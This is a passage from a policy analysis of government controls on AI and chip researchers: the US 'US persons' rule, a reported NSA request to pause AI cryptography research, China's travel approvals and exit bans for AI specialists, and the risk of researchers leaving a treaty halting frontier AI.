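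Nobody published a full count of the people affected. Gordon cites a Nikkei Asia estimate that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals with American citizenship in China's chip industry. Jeong's *What about US export controls* cites a Wall Street Journal count of 43 Americans in senior positions at 16 Chinese chip companies. That count leaves out ordinary engineers and the support staff whom foreign suppliers withdrew. These workers probably mattered more in the first week than the executives did.

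The rule is now narrower than some early reactions suggested. The current version, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, applies to people who authorise a shipment, deliver it or service the equipment. It exempts clerical work, such as preparing financial documents. It also exempts Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed friendly countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the firm. The restriction on individuals therefore mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese companies. The government presumes it will refuse most of their licence applications.

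Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai maker of chipmaking tools, shows how a company could adapt. Gerald Yin, an American citizen who had worked at Intel, Applied Materials and Lam Research, founded it in 2004. Days after the rule appeared, AMEC announced that its research, production and sales were normal, according to SCMP's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business operating normal*. Zhang reports in *Tech war* that two American directors left the board within months, citing personal reasons.

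Two other Americans later came off AMEC's official list of core technical personnel, which shrank from nine people to seven. Both remained employees, according to Shen's *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*, but it is unclear from the company's filing whether their work changed or only their titles. Yin stayed in charge. By January 2026 he had given up his American citizenship and regained his Chinese nationality, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). His reasons may have had nothing to do with the rule, but people who give up American citizenship and live in China are no longer "US persons".

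### What happened to Chinese chipmaking

China continued to make more advanced chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, well beyond the rule's threshold. By 2025 YMTC was selling flash memory with more than 200 layers, although the United States had also put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022. AMEC's revenue roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of the extreme-ultraviolet machine needed for the most advanced chips, though the prototype had not yet produced a working chip.

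The rule may still have had an effect. SMIC had already made 7-nanometre chips before October 2022, so the Huawei phone is weak evidence about what happened afterwards. China's best factories remain behind TSMC's, and the gap might be smaller without the rule.

The effect of the limits on people probably can't be separated from the effects of other measures. The same package restricted machines, parts and finished chips, and the Netherlands and Japan later added their own controls. China also spent heavily on replacing foreign suppliers. If a factory lost its American engineers and couldn't buy new American tools, its output doesn't show which mattered more.

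The rule also gave Chinese companies a reason to train local staff and buy local equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements* reports that Yin said he was confident China was on track for "basic" self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools. Yin has a commercial interest in that forecast because he sells such tools, but AMEC's growth suggests that demand for them was real. The rule sharply disrupted the industry for a few weeks and probably did some lasting harm, but it did not stop the industry from advancing.

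### Could the rule cover AI training?

A version for AI might require US persons to get a licence before they direct or substantially assist a training run above 10^24 operations for a company based in a rival country. US persons already need a licence for any employment that they know may assist Chinese military intelligence, whatever the technology, and the government refuses by default. That rule covers training a model for a Chinese spy agency, but generally not a job at a commercial company such as Moonshot.

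The Commerce Department would need a legal basis for going further. Its chipmaking rule rests on the argument that advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction. The department could make the same argument about frontier models, but its case would be stronger if Congress named AI in the law. The ENFORCE Act would have let the department control Americans' activities involving certain AI systems. A House committee approved the bill in 2024, but it did not become law.

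The exemptions in export law are a bigger obstacle. The chipmaking rule doesn't cover published information or technology that arises from fundamental research, which broadly means research whose results scientists normally publish and have not agreed to keep secret. The rule still controls a lot of chipmaking technology, because companies keep the exact settings of their machines secret. In AI, the exemptions would cover the transformer, the logbook of Meta's OPT-175B run, the published design of Kimi K3 and the contents of thousands of papers.

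That would leave only unpublished results and tacit knowledge under control. Suppose Anna Weber, the pre-training engineer from the earlier example, is an American who takes a job at Moonshot in Beijing. She could legally explain any published method, but if she added that only three of 20 published methods work at full scale, she would probably be passing on controlled technology. A prosecutor would have to prove what she had said in a meeting in Beijing and that it had not already been published.

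The law would be easier to enforce if it banned the job rather than the information. The ban on assisting military intelligence does this by covering any employment that may help. A prosecutor would only have to prove that Weber worked on a qualifying run, which a contract, a visa or an author list might show. But qualifying runs would be harder to identify than advanced chip factories. A factory stays in one place and its products can be taken apart to see how they were made, whereas a company can rent chips in another country and publish nothing about the run.

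The 2022 restrictions took effect quickly largely because of employers. ASML and Lam had American business to protect and could order their engineers home the same day. The engineers also had to be in the factory to service the machines. An American who works for a Chinese AI lab has no American employer to recall her, and one who advises the lab in secret can do so from home in the United States.

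Citizenship is also a poor test of who is likely to leave. A Chinese researcher without a green card who works at a laboratory in San Francisco is a "US person" only while he is in the United States. American labs employ many such researchers, so the rule could bind an American who has no plan to leave but not a colleague who goes home. Deemed-export controls could fill part of the gap by limiting what these researchers learn, but would also drive some of them to leave.

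A halt would require a different law, because the chipmaking rule restricts help for a rival but leaves the same work legal at home. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States would have to ban the research for everyone on its territory, including university research that export law exempts. It could also apply the ban to its citizens abroad, as the chipmaking rule does, which would cover Americans who moved to countries outside the treaty.

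### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the American government reportedly restricted a group of AI researchers without using any of these laws. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

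The New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also reportedly asked them to confine further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

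On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

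By contrast, a Reuters story published on 7 December cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement neither confirms nor denies a pause, so the accounts can be reconciled, but the public evidence for a pause comes from anonymous sources.

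The NSA is also considering formal restrictions. People in the AI industry might need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the restrictions would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for private staff on government projects, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

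A clearance requirement would in effect be a personal licence, and it would exclude many foreign researchers because the United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. The companies would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

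The NSA has asked for restraint before. In 1981, after several years of conflict between the agency and academic cryptographers, a study group proposed that cryptographers voluntarily send it their papers before publication, and some did. In the 1990s the government tried to control the export of strong encryption and largely failed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the new effort to fail too, because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide how such sensitive work is done and who sees the results.

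Delay is damaging if rivals are close. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. This is only a rough guide, because a lab's position in cryptography may differ from its position in general capability.

If the reports are right, a government request achieved within weeks what a statute might have taken years to do. It covered one narrow subject and a few companies, all of which had reasons to keep the government's goodwill. It also had none of the protections a statute could provide. The public doesn't know who may join the small team, how long the limits last or how a researcher could challenge her exclusion. Because the request was reportedly made to companies, a cryptographer who resigned would be free to continue her work at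 a university unless another law or her contract prevented it.

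## China's travel controls on AI specialists

China has gone further than any other country in controlling AI researchers directly. According to unnamed sources, officials make some specialists at private companies ask permission before going abroad. Published rules in force since September 2026 also let the government impose an exit ban on anyone who breaks technology export rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

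### From advice to approval

For years China has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, whose employers often keep their passports. These restrictions mostly did not cover private technology companies or start-ups, where most of China's best AI engineers work.

The government started with advice. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the American authorities would detain them as bargaining chips. That March, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Some engineers at private firms also had to tell the authorities about foreign trips, though they did not necessarily need approval.

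Approval to travel abroad became compulsory for some AI specialists in early 2026. On 26 May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun restricting people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A fuller version of the same story, ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), says the agencies had notified founders, researchers and executives. The agencies chose people for their importance to the country, not only for their seniority or employer. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

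The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that top engineers at several companies had to hand over their passports to their employers. It attributes this to Bloomberg, but the version of Bloomberg's report in ThePrint mentions the practice only at state-owned companies, so it is less certain that private labs other than DeepSeek hold their engineers' passports.

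### The Manus affair

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore. At the end of 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The deal caused a backlash in China over the loss of technology and talent. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese authorities had barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving the country while they investigated.

In April 2026 China demanded that Meta undo its purchase of Manus. Meta has since begun to separate the two companies' operations and data systems, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？* ("Afraid they will all go to America?"). Meta's engineers will still have what they learned from Manus while the companies worked together.

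After Manus moved to Singapore, the Chinese government could still stop its founders from leaving when they were in China. It had strong reasons to act, since an acquisition gives a competitor a whole team and its code, which is worth more than hiring the same engineers one at a time. The government barred the founders from leaving months before the September rules, so it already had the power to stop individual AI specialists at the border.

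Bloomberg's sources said the travel approvals were not necessarily connected with Manus. But the government also tightened its control of companies that move technology abroad, through new rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, the rules restrict sending technical staff abroad, training them there or giving technical guidance across borders where this involves prohibited exports.

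### The rules of September 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved new exit and entry rules on 29 June. Premier Li Qiang signed them on 22 July as Order No. 841, and the government published them on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The rules have 19 articles, most of which are unrelated to technology.

Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 allows exit bans on Chinese citizens for three reasons:

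- Immigration authorities can ban people who have served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts from six months to three years.
- State Council departments or provincial governments can ban people who have broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. This ban also lasts from six months to three years, starting when the person returns to China.
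- The Ministry of Commerce and other State Council departments can ban people who have violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for this ban.

The ban for conduct abroad could also affect AI researchers. A provincial government can impose it after a Chinese embassy has verified what the person did, a procedure that the advocacy group Human Rights in China highlights (HRIC, 2026). A researcher who has worked at an American lab might go home to see her parents and be barred from leaving for up to three years because officials consider something she did there illegal and harmful to China.

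Article 3 requires travellers to give truthful reasons for a trip and lets officers ask for documents and electronic data. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) confirms that officers can refuse permission to leave if a traveller makes a false statement. An engineer who says she is going on holiday when she has a job interview in California therefore risks being stopped from leaving simply because she lied.

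The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) say the order does not create a general system of exit approval. They read Article 4 as requiring a violation, so the government can't use the order to stop someone merely because of their occupation or employer. They also point to Article 12(5) of the existing exit and entry law, which lets State Council departments stop anyone who may endanger national security and interests, whether or not the person has broken an export rule. That clause is broad enough to cover a leading AI researcher, though Bloomberg's sources did not say which law the agencies were using.

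It is also unclear how much training know-how the export rules cover. Since 2020, China's list of restricted technology exports has included some AI methods, such as personalised recommendation algorithms. Song and Guan warn companies that conversations, remote access and cloud storage might count as transfers of controlled technology. They advise checks before core technical staff travel, and a review before anyone joins a foreign competitor. If companies follow this advice, many will keep their own lists of sensitive employees.

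### How the two systems differ

| | Travel approval, according to unnamed sources | Technology exit ban, according to the written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People whom officials consider important to the country, and some relatives | Chinese citizens who break export or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security |
| Who decides | Government agencies, unnamed | Ministry of Commerce or other State Council departments |
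| How people find out | An agency tells them | Written notice, with exceptions |
| What they must do | Get approval before going abroad | Stay in China until the ban ends |
| How long it lasts | Unknown | No limit stated |
| How to challenge it | Unknown | The notice must explain how |

Suppose a researcher, Chen Lan, leads pre-training at a private lab in Hangzhou and wants to attend a conference in Vancouver. An agency has already told her that she needs permission. She applies, and the agency refuses. Because she has not broken any rules, the refusal is not an exit ban under Article 4, and she may never receive a written reason.

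If Chen goes to the airport anyway, whether she can leave depends on whether an agency has formally told immigration officers to stop her. Song and Guan draw this distinction for public officials, who often need their employer's permission to travel. Failing to get that permission is normally an internal disciplinary matter, and border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has imposed one. But if Chen's employer has her passport, she can't leave even if no agency has told the officers to stop her.

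Her deputy has heard nothing from any agency. He can still travel, but he can't check whether he will be next, because the government doesn't publish a list or criteria. Outsiders don't know how many people need approval, which jobs or levels of seniority are covered, or how often agencies refuse. They also don't know whether the restriction ends when someone resigns. If it does, Chen could quit her job and then leave the country. Otherwise, the government must be keeping track of former employees, which is one of the hardest parts of running a register.

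### Spouses and children

On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that agencies had begun telling some founders and company heads that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short trips. Two sources said agencies had notified several specialists, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian news site that quotes the report at length. The government reportedly plans to add more people over time. It has not banned all travel by these families, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the relatives of every restricted specialist.

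吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* ("Ever wider controls: even families' short trips reportedly need approval"), says the official aim is to prevent specialists or their close relatives from becoming a channel for leaks, but also mentions speculation that the government wants to stop whole families from fleeing. The speculation explains the rule better, at least for children, who are unlikely to know anything about training a model. A researcher whose family stays in China has a strong reason to return.

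吳 presents the September rules as the legal basis for these wider restrictions. It is doubtful that they justify restricting families, because a child going on holiday has not violated an export rule. The older law's broad security clause is a more likely basis, or the agencies may simply rely on people's reluctance to disobey them.

China has used exit restrictions on families before. In *EU action needed to end China's exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026), Amnesty International accuses the authorities of using vague national security grounds to keep activists and their relatives in the country.

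### Stated reasons and vague terms

The rules' stated purpose is to bring order to travel in and out of China, protect travellers' rights, and safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests. At a press briefing, officials said the rules mainly filled gaps in three areas: the safety of Chinese citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners, and the regulation of visa agents and similar businesses. Technology leaks were not among the three, although much of the foreign attention to the rules focused on them.

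Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore objects that officials can define security and criminal activity vaguely and easily change the definitions. He told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses this power only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University thinks the rules also signal that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas. Vague wording may strengthen that signal, because people who don't know exactly what is prohibited are likely to avoid anything close to it. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident who began to worry when posts about 15 September filled his social media.

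Article 6 is the main protection against arbitrary use. It requires officials to give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to seek redress. But they may withhold the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could probably describe almost any frontier AI case as a matter of national security, so the exception may apply to the people who most need the protection. Hamamoto (2026) observes in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* that such a person might learn of a ban only at the airport.

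Hamamoto, whose company sells export-control services, found no detailed implementing rules as of 6 November and no reported use of the new power. Officials may still have used it, since they can keep a ban secret and a researcher who still lives and works in China has little to gain from telling a journalist about one.

### Will researchers leave earlier?

Bloomberg's May report suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the policy could have the opposite of its intended effect, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* suggests that engineers could leave before officials list them. Both articles are based on Bloomberg's report, so they are not independent evidence, and none of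 the three gives the number of people who have left for this reason.

The prediction is still plausible, because a young engineer can avoid the restriction only by leaving before she becomes important. Let L be the number of listed people, m the share of them who would otherwise emigrate in a year, and b the share of those moves that the policy prevents. Let U be the number of unlisted engineers, and x the extra share of them who leave because they fear being listed later. Then:

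Net number of people kept in China each year = bmL − xU

Consider a hypothetical case in which officials list 500 people, 4% of whom would otherwise emigrate each year, and the policy prevents 90% of those moves. China keeps 18 people a year. If there are 10,000 unlisted engineers, the gain disappears once an extra 0.18% of them, also 18 people, leave each year. A very small reaction among younger engineers could therefore cancel the policy's direct effect.

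At first, the controls benefit China more than a simple count of people suggests, because 18 senior researchers know much more than 18 beginners. That could change within a few years because, as David Luan observed, some of the best researchers are fairly new to the field. Adding more names to the list would prevent more departures but also give more young engineers a reason to leave.

The restrictions may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning. The Australian Institute of International Affairs warns ambitious scientists that they may not be free to leave again if they go back. If they stay abroad, China would lose the experience they gained in foreign labs.

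Li, an analyst at the Singapore research institute RSIS, says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that elite researchers and founders may still have the connections and money to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs move less. Li was describing visa restrictions and security reviews in several countries as well as China's travel scrutiny. China's travel approvals target the elite, so they could reduce movement in the one group Li thought might keep moving. Whichever group moves less, less tacit knowledge would cross borders, including knowledge that Chinese labs would have gained from abroad.

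### What this shows about feasibility

China has shown that a government can start restricting selected people at private AI companies without publishing a register or waiting for a new law. This was easier for China because officials already controlled travel by state employees, large technology companies depend on the government's goodwill, and a researcher is unlikely to overturn a security decision in court.

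A democracy would find the policy much harder to copy. The Australian Institute of International Affairs calls restrictions on this scale unthinkable in the West. For people whose training was publicly funded, it suggests milder conditions, such as a cooling-off period before certain jobs or a duty to report later employment.

American courts have treated foreign travel as a protected liberty since *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), and in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) the Supreme Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of communist organisations. But in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the court let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. A travel restriction based on an individual's dangerous conduct would therefore be easier to defend than one covering every engineer who had worked on a large training run.

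China's travel controls are better evidence that a government can impose such restrictions than that they work. Without figures on refusals, evasion or departures, nobody outside the government can tell how much know-how has stayed in China because of them. A border check also doesn't stop a researcher from explaining a training method on a video call.

China's travel controls are even weaker evidence about a halt, because they keep researchers at work. Chen Lan can still train frontier models in Hangzhou even though she can't travel to Vancouver, and her employer has good reason to cooperate because it wants to keep her. Under a halt, the government would have to close her project and make sure that neither she nor the lab restarted it in secret. Border officers can check everyone who boards a plane, but there is no similar checkpoint for someone testing a new method on eight chips.

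Travel controls would also have to be more effective to enforce a halt than to help China compete with the United States. If China wants to stay close behind the United States or overtake it, keeping most of its best people for a few more years is valuable, even if some leave. But a few experienced people helping a secret project could be enough to defeat a halt.

Travel approval could still help if China joined a halt, by stopping researchers from moving to a country outside the agreement. But it would make compliance in China harder to verify. Scher's idea of asylum for whistleblowers and their families would be little help to an engineer whose husband and children needed permission for even a short trip.

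## Researchers who leave for countries outside an agreement

If an agreement bans frontier research in some countries, people who want to continue it have a reason to move to countries that allow it. In a later defence of the draft treaty, MIRI accepts that this is a serious problem. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a country outside the agreement would gain a lot by attracting even a handful of them. Critics can add that registers, interviews and travel limits make staying less attractive, and so cause some of the departures that governments want to prevent.

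### How many would leave

Suppose 1,000 people could lead or greatly strengthen a frontier project, which is about David Luan's upper figure. Each has a 0.5% chance of moving to a non-party state in a given year. On average, five leave. If they all decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^1,000 ≈ 99.3%

A government that had to keep every one of these researchers would almost certainly fail in the first year. To have even a 50% chance of losing none, it would need to cut each researcher's yearly chance of leaving to about 0.07%.

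However, one departure is a disaster only if one person is enough to cause it, and people often move together. The table compares two cases for the same 1,000 people. In the first, each person decides independently. In the second, they work in 40 teams of 25, and each team has a 0.5% chance per year of leaving as a group. In both cases, an average of five people leave each year.

| People who leave within a year | Chance if each decides alone | Chance if whole teams move |
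|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.3% | 18% |
| At least 2 | 96% | 18% |
| At least 10 | 3% | 18% |
| At least 25 | Less than one in a billion | 18% |

If teams move together, no one leaves in most years, but when a team does leave, a non-party state gains a group that already knows how to work together. Over ten years, the chance of losing at least one team is 87%. The real pattern is probably somewhere between the two columns. For example, two colleagues soon followed John Jumper from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, but most of his old team did not.

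Individual departures also add up. If 0.5% of the 1,000 researchers left each year, about 25 would have left after five years, though they might be scattered across several countries and some of their knowledge would be out of date.

The largest group of researchers that could leave an agreement together is all those in a country that withdraws. Under the draft treaty, a withdrawing state must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets useful for building superintelligence, but this process cannot remove its engineers' knowledge.

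### What they could do without many chips

Luan thought newcomers could become useful quickly alongside a couple of experienced people, and the core team behind South Korea's A.X K1 had 25 people. A country with good engineers might therefore need very few researchers from abroad, and might eventually need none. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover Institution study could trace, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions.

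Chips are harder to replace. MIRI points out that American companies design most AI chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could cut off the supply, and the chips already outside it would gradually wear out or become obsolete. A country outside the agreement could try to rent chips in a member country, but inspectors would be monitoring those chips. Scher and colleagues add that the coalition could ban such rentals.

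A modest stock of chips would still be useful. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million. Running at full speed, they could perform the 4 × 10^24 operations behind DeepSeek-R1 in 46 days. They would need just over two years for GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Real training runs are considerably slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. With this cluster, a small group of departing researchers could probably rebuild an early-2025 model within months, but could not keep up with the best models of 2026.

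Better algorithms would change that. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, then after two years the same cluster could complete the GPT-5 run in 85 days. A small group working alone would almost certainly make slower progress, since researchers around the world produced the threefold rate. MIRI expects that a state with little compute would need many years of research to make up for the coalition's advantage in chips. Experienced researchers would shorten that time, and Barnett's study suggests that they could discover about half of any new methods with no more than eight H100s.

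The most dangerous destination is therefore a country that has many chips but lacks people who know how to use them. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join the agreement. If they all join, researchers who leave for countries outside it are much less of a concern.

### Inventors who left Michigan

Some of the best evidence that restrictions drive skilled people away comes from within the United States. Michigan accidentally made non-competes enforceable in 1985, and *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) examined whether inventors then left for states where the clauses remained unenforceable.

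As in the earlier Michigan study, they tracked inventors through patents, but they counted a move only when an inventor changed both employer and state. They matched Michigan inventors with similar ones in ten states that never enforced non-competes, including California. The matched sample contained 23,351 patents from 1975 to 1996.

| Share of patents showing a move to a non-enforcing state | Before the change | After the change |
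|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| Comparison states | 0.20% | 0.13% |

The share rose by a third in Michigan and fell by a third in the comparison states, so it doubled relative to them. Moves from Michigan to states that did enforce non-competes became less common, which suggests that inventors were avoiding the clauses and not simply leaving a declining economy. The result also held when the researchers left out moves to California. They found no significant effect when they ran the same test on Ohio, or when they assumed that Michigan's law had changed a year earlier or later.

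The most valuable inventors reacted most strongly. The relative increase was 236% among inventors with more collaborators than the median and 37% among the rest. Inventors with highly cited patents also reacted more than others. A control on AI researchers could likewise drive away a few of the people it is most important to keep, while nearly everyone else stays.

Even after the change, only about one Michigan patent in 300 showed a move to a non-enforcing state. If controls on AI researchers also doubled the rate of departure, ten of the 1,000 people in the example would leave each year instead of five.

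That doubling is weak evidence of how many researchers would leave under a halt. An inventor can move from Detroit to San Francisco without a visa, a new language or much risk of arrest, so a similar rule would probably push fewer people abroad than to another state. But a non-compete usually lasts a year or two, while a halt might close a researcher's field for decades, giving them a much stronger reason to leave.

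### Chinese-born scientists in the United States

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that it mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin over matters such as undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. It openly investigated about 150 academics and prosecuted about two dozen. Police arrested Gang Chen, a prominent engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

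Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million scientific papers to count Chinese-origin scientists who moved back to China. By 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists were returning each year as in 2005–2010, and three to four times as many experienced ones. By 2021, both numbers had reached about five to six times their 2005–2010 levels, except in the life sciences.

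The increase after 2018 is consistent with the investigations driving people out, but it doesn't prove that they did. Returns had been rising for years, China was offering more money and better laboratories, and the study has no comparison group that faced the same attractions without the investigations. Xie and colleagues also stress that very few researchers left compared with the number who stayed.

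Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Junior faculty were more likely to have considered leaving. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people may have been more likely to respond. Many respondents also cited anti-Asian violence, which would have worried them even if there had been no investigations.

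Far fewer researchers leave than consider leaving. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) examined 675 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere.

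Ten departures from a sample of 100 over six years is about 1.7% a year, more than three times the rate in the example. Because the sample is small, the true share who went to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 17%. Most of those who left were also returning to a home country with a large AI industry. A typical country outside the agreement would have less to offer, and China would be a party to the draft treaty.

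A country can retain most researchers and still lose an important one. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. Yang didn't build K3 alone, and somebody else might have founded a similar company. But the study counts him as 1% of the sample, which is a poor measure of how much China gained from his return.

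### Russian weapons scientists

The collapse of the Soviet Union is a closer parallel to a halt, because it left many people with dangerous skills short of work and money. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, and 21% said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea.

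The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, reports that scientists who had worked on weapons were neither more nor less likely than others to consider such a move. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to consider it. Most respondents favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, so even people whom such controls might affect can support them.

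The survey missed some of the people who mattered most because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Tikhonov (2001) had earlier surveyed five closed nuclear cities and three missile companies and also concluded that a significant share of the experts might sell their services.

Few Russian weapons scientists seem to have left to work for countries of concern. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few had sold their secrets by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders and handymen. The record for biological weapons is less reassuring. About 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and nobody knows how many went to countries of concern, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Igor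 Domaradskij, a former director of a Biopreparat laboratory, wrote that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

Moving to North Korea means giving up far more than saying yes to a survey does. Some respondents may also have hidden their willingness from American-funded researchers. The 21% is therefore a poor forecast of departures and could be too high or too low. If one in 40 of the willing respondents had left each year, the yearly departure rate would have been about 0.5%, the same as in the opening example.

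### Duties that follow people abroad

According to MIRI's later defence, the draft treaty's ban on assisting banned research imposes duties on people and organisations wherever they go. Citizens of a party state could not lawfully fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a non-party state, and wants governments to discourage anyone with sensitive knowledge from visiting such states.

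The treaty text doesn't clearly cover an engineer who has emigrated, because she may no longer be within her old country's jurisdiction. Each party state would have to extend its own ban to its citizens abroad, as the American chipmaking rule does.

Suppose Anna Weber, the engineer whose pre-training project the treaty closed, takes a job in a non-party state. American prosecutors can charge her, but they need the local police to arrest her and a local court to send her home. Most extradition treaties apply only to conduct that is a crime in both countries, and her work is legal where she now lives. The government there may also be paying her salary. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens, so becoming a citizen there would protect her further. MIRI doesn't discuss extradition.

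In a discouraging example from nuclear history, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 and took centrifuge designs and information about suppliers home to Pakistan. He had worked for a Dutch contractor to the uranium-enrichment company Urenco. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. Pakistan never handed him over, and he became a national hero for his part in building its bomb.

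An arrest warrant could still make Weber's life much harder. She could not safely visit her parents in California, attend a conference in a party state or even change planes in one. Banks in party states could freeze her savings. If nearly every country joined, she would be confined to the few that hadn't, a severe restriction for a 30-year-old. The threat of arrest would be much weaker against someone returning to a home country outside the agreement, where his family already lives. It would also be weak in the early years, when many countries had yet to join.

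Threatening arrest also discourages people from coming back. If Weber decided after a year that the project was dangerous, her safest choice might be to stay and keep quiet. The draft treaty forbids governments to retaliate against whistleblowers with criminal charges, but it is unclear whether this would protect her from prosecution for work she did before reporting the project. Promising immunity to people who return early and tell inspectors what they know would probably be more useful than a few prosecutions.

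When a government can't reach the researchers, it can act against the project. MIRI describes escalating from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. Acting against a data centre doesn't require extradition, but it could cause a serious conflict with the country that owns it.

### Paying scientists to stay

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) tried to give weapons scientists a reason to refuse offers from abroad. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992, and it began funding projects in 1994 from its base in Moscow. A sister centre opened in Ukraine.

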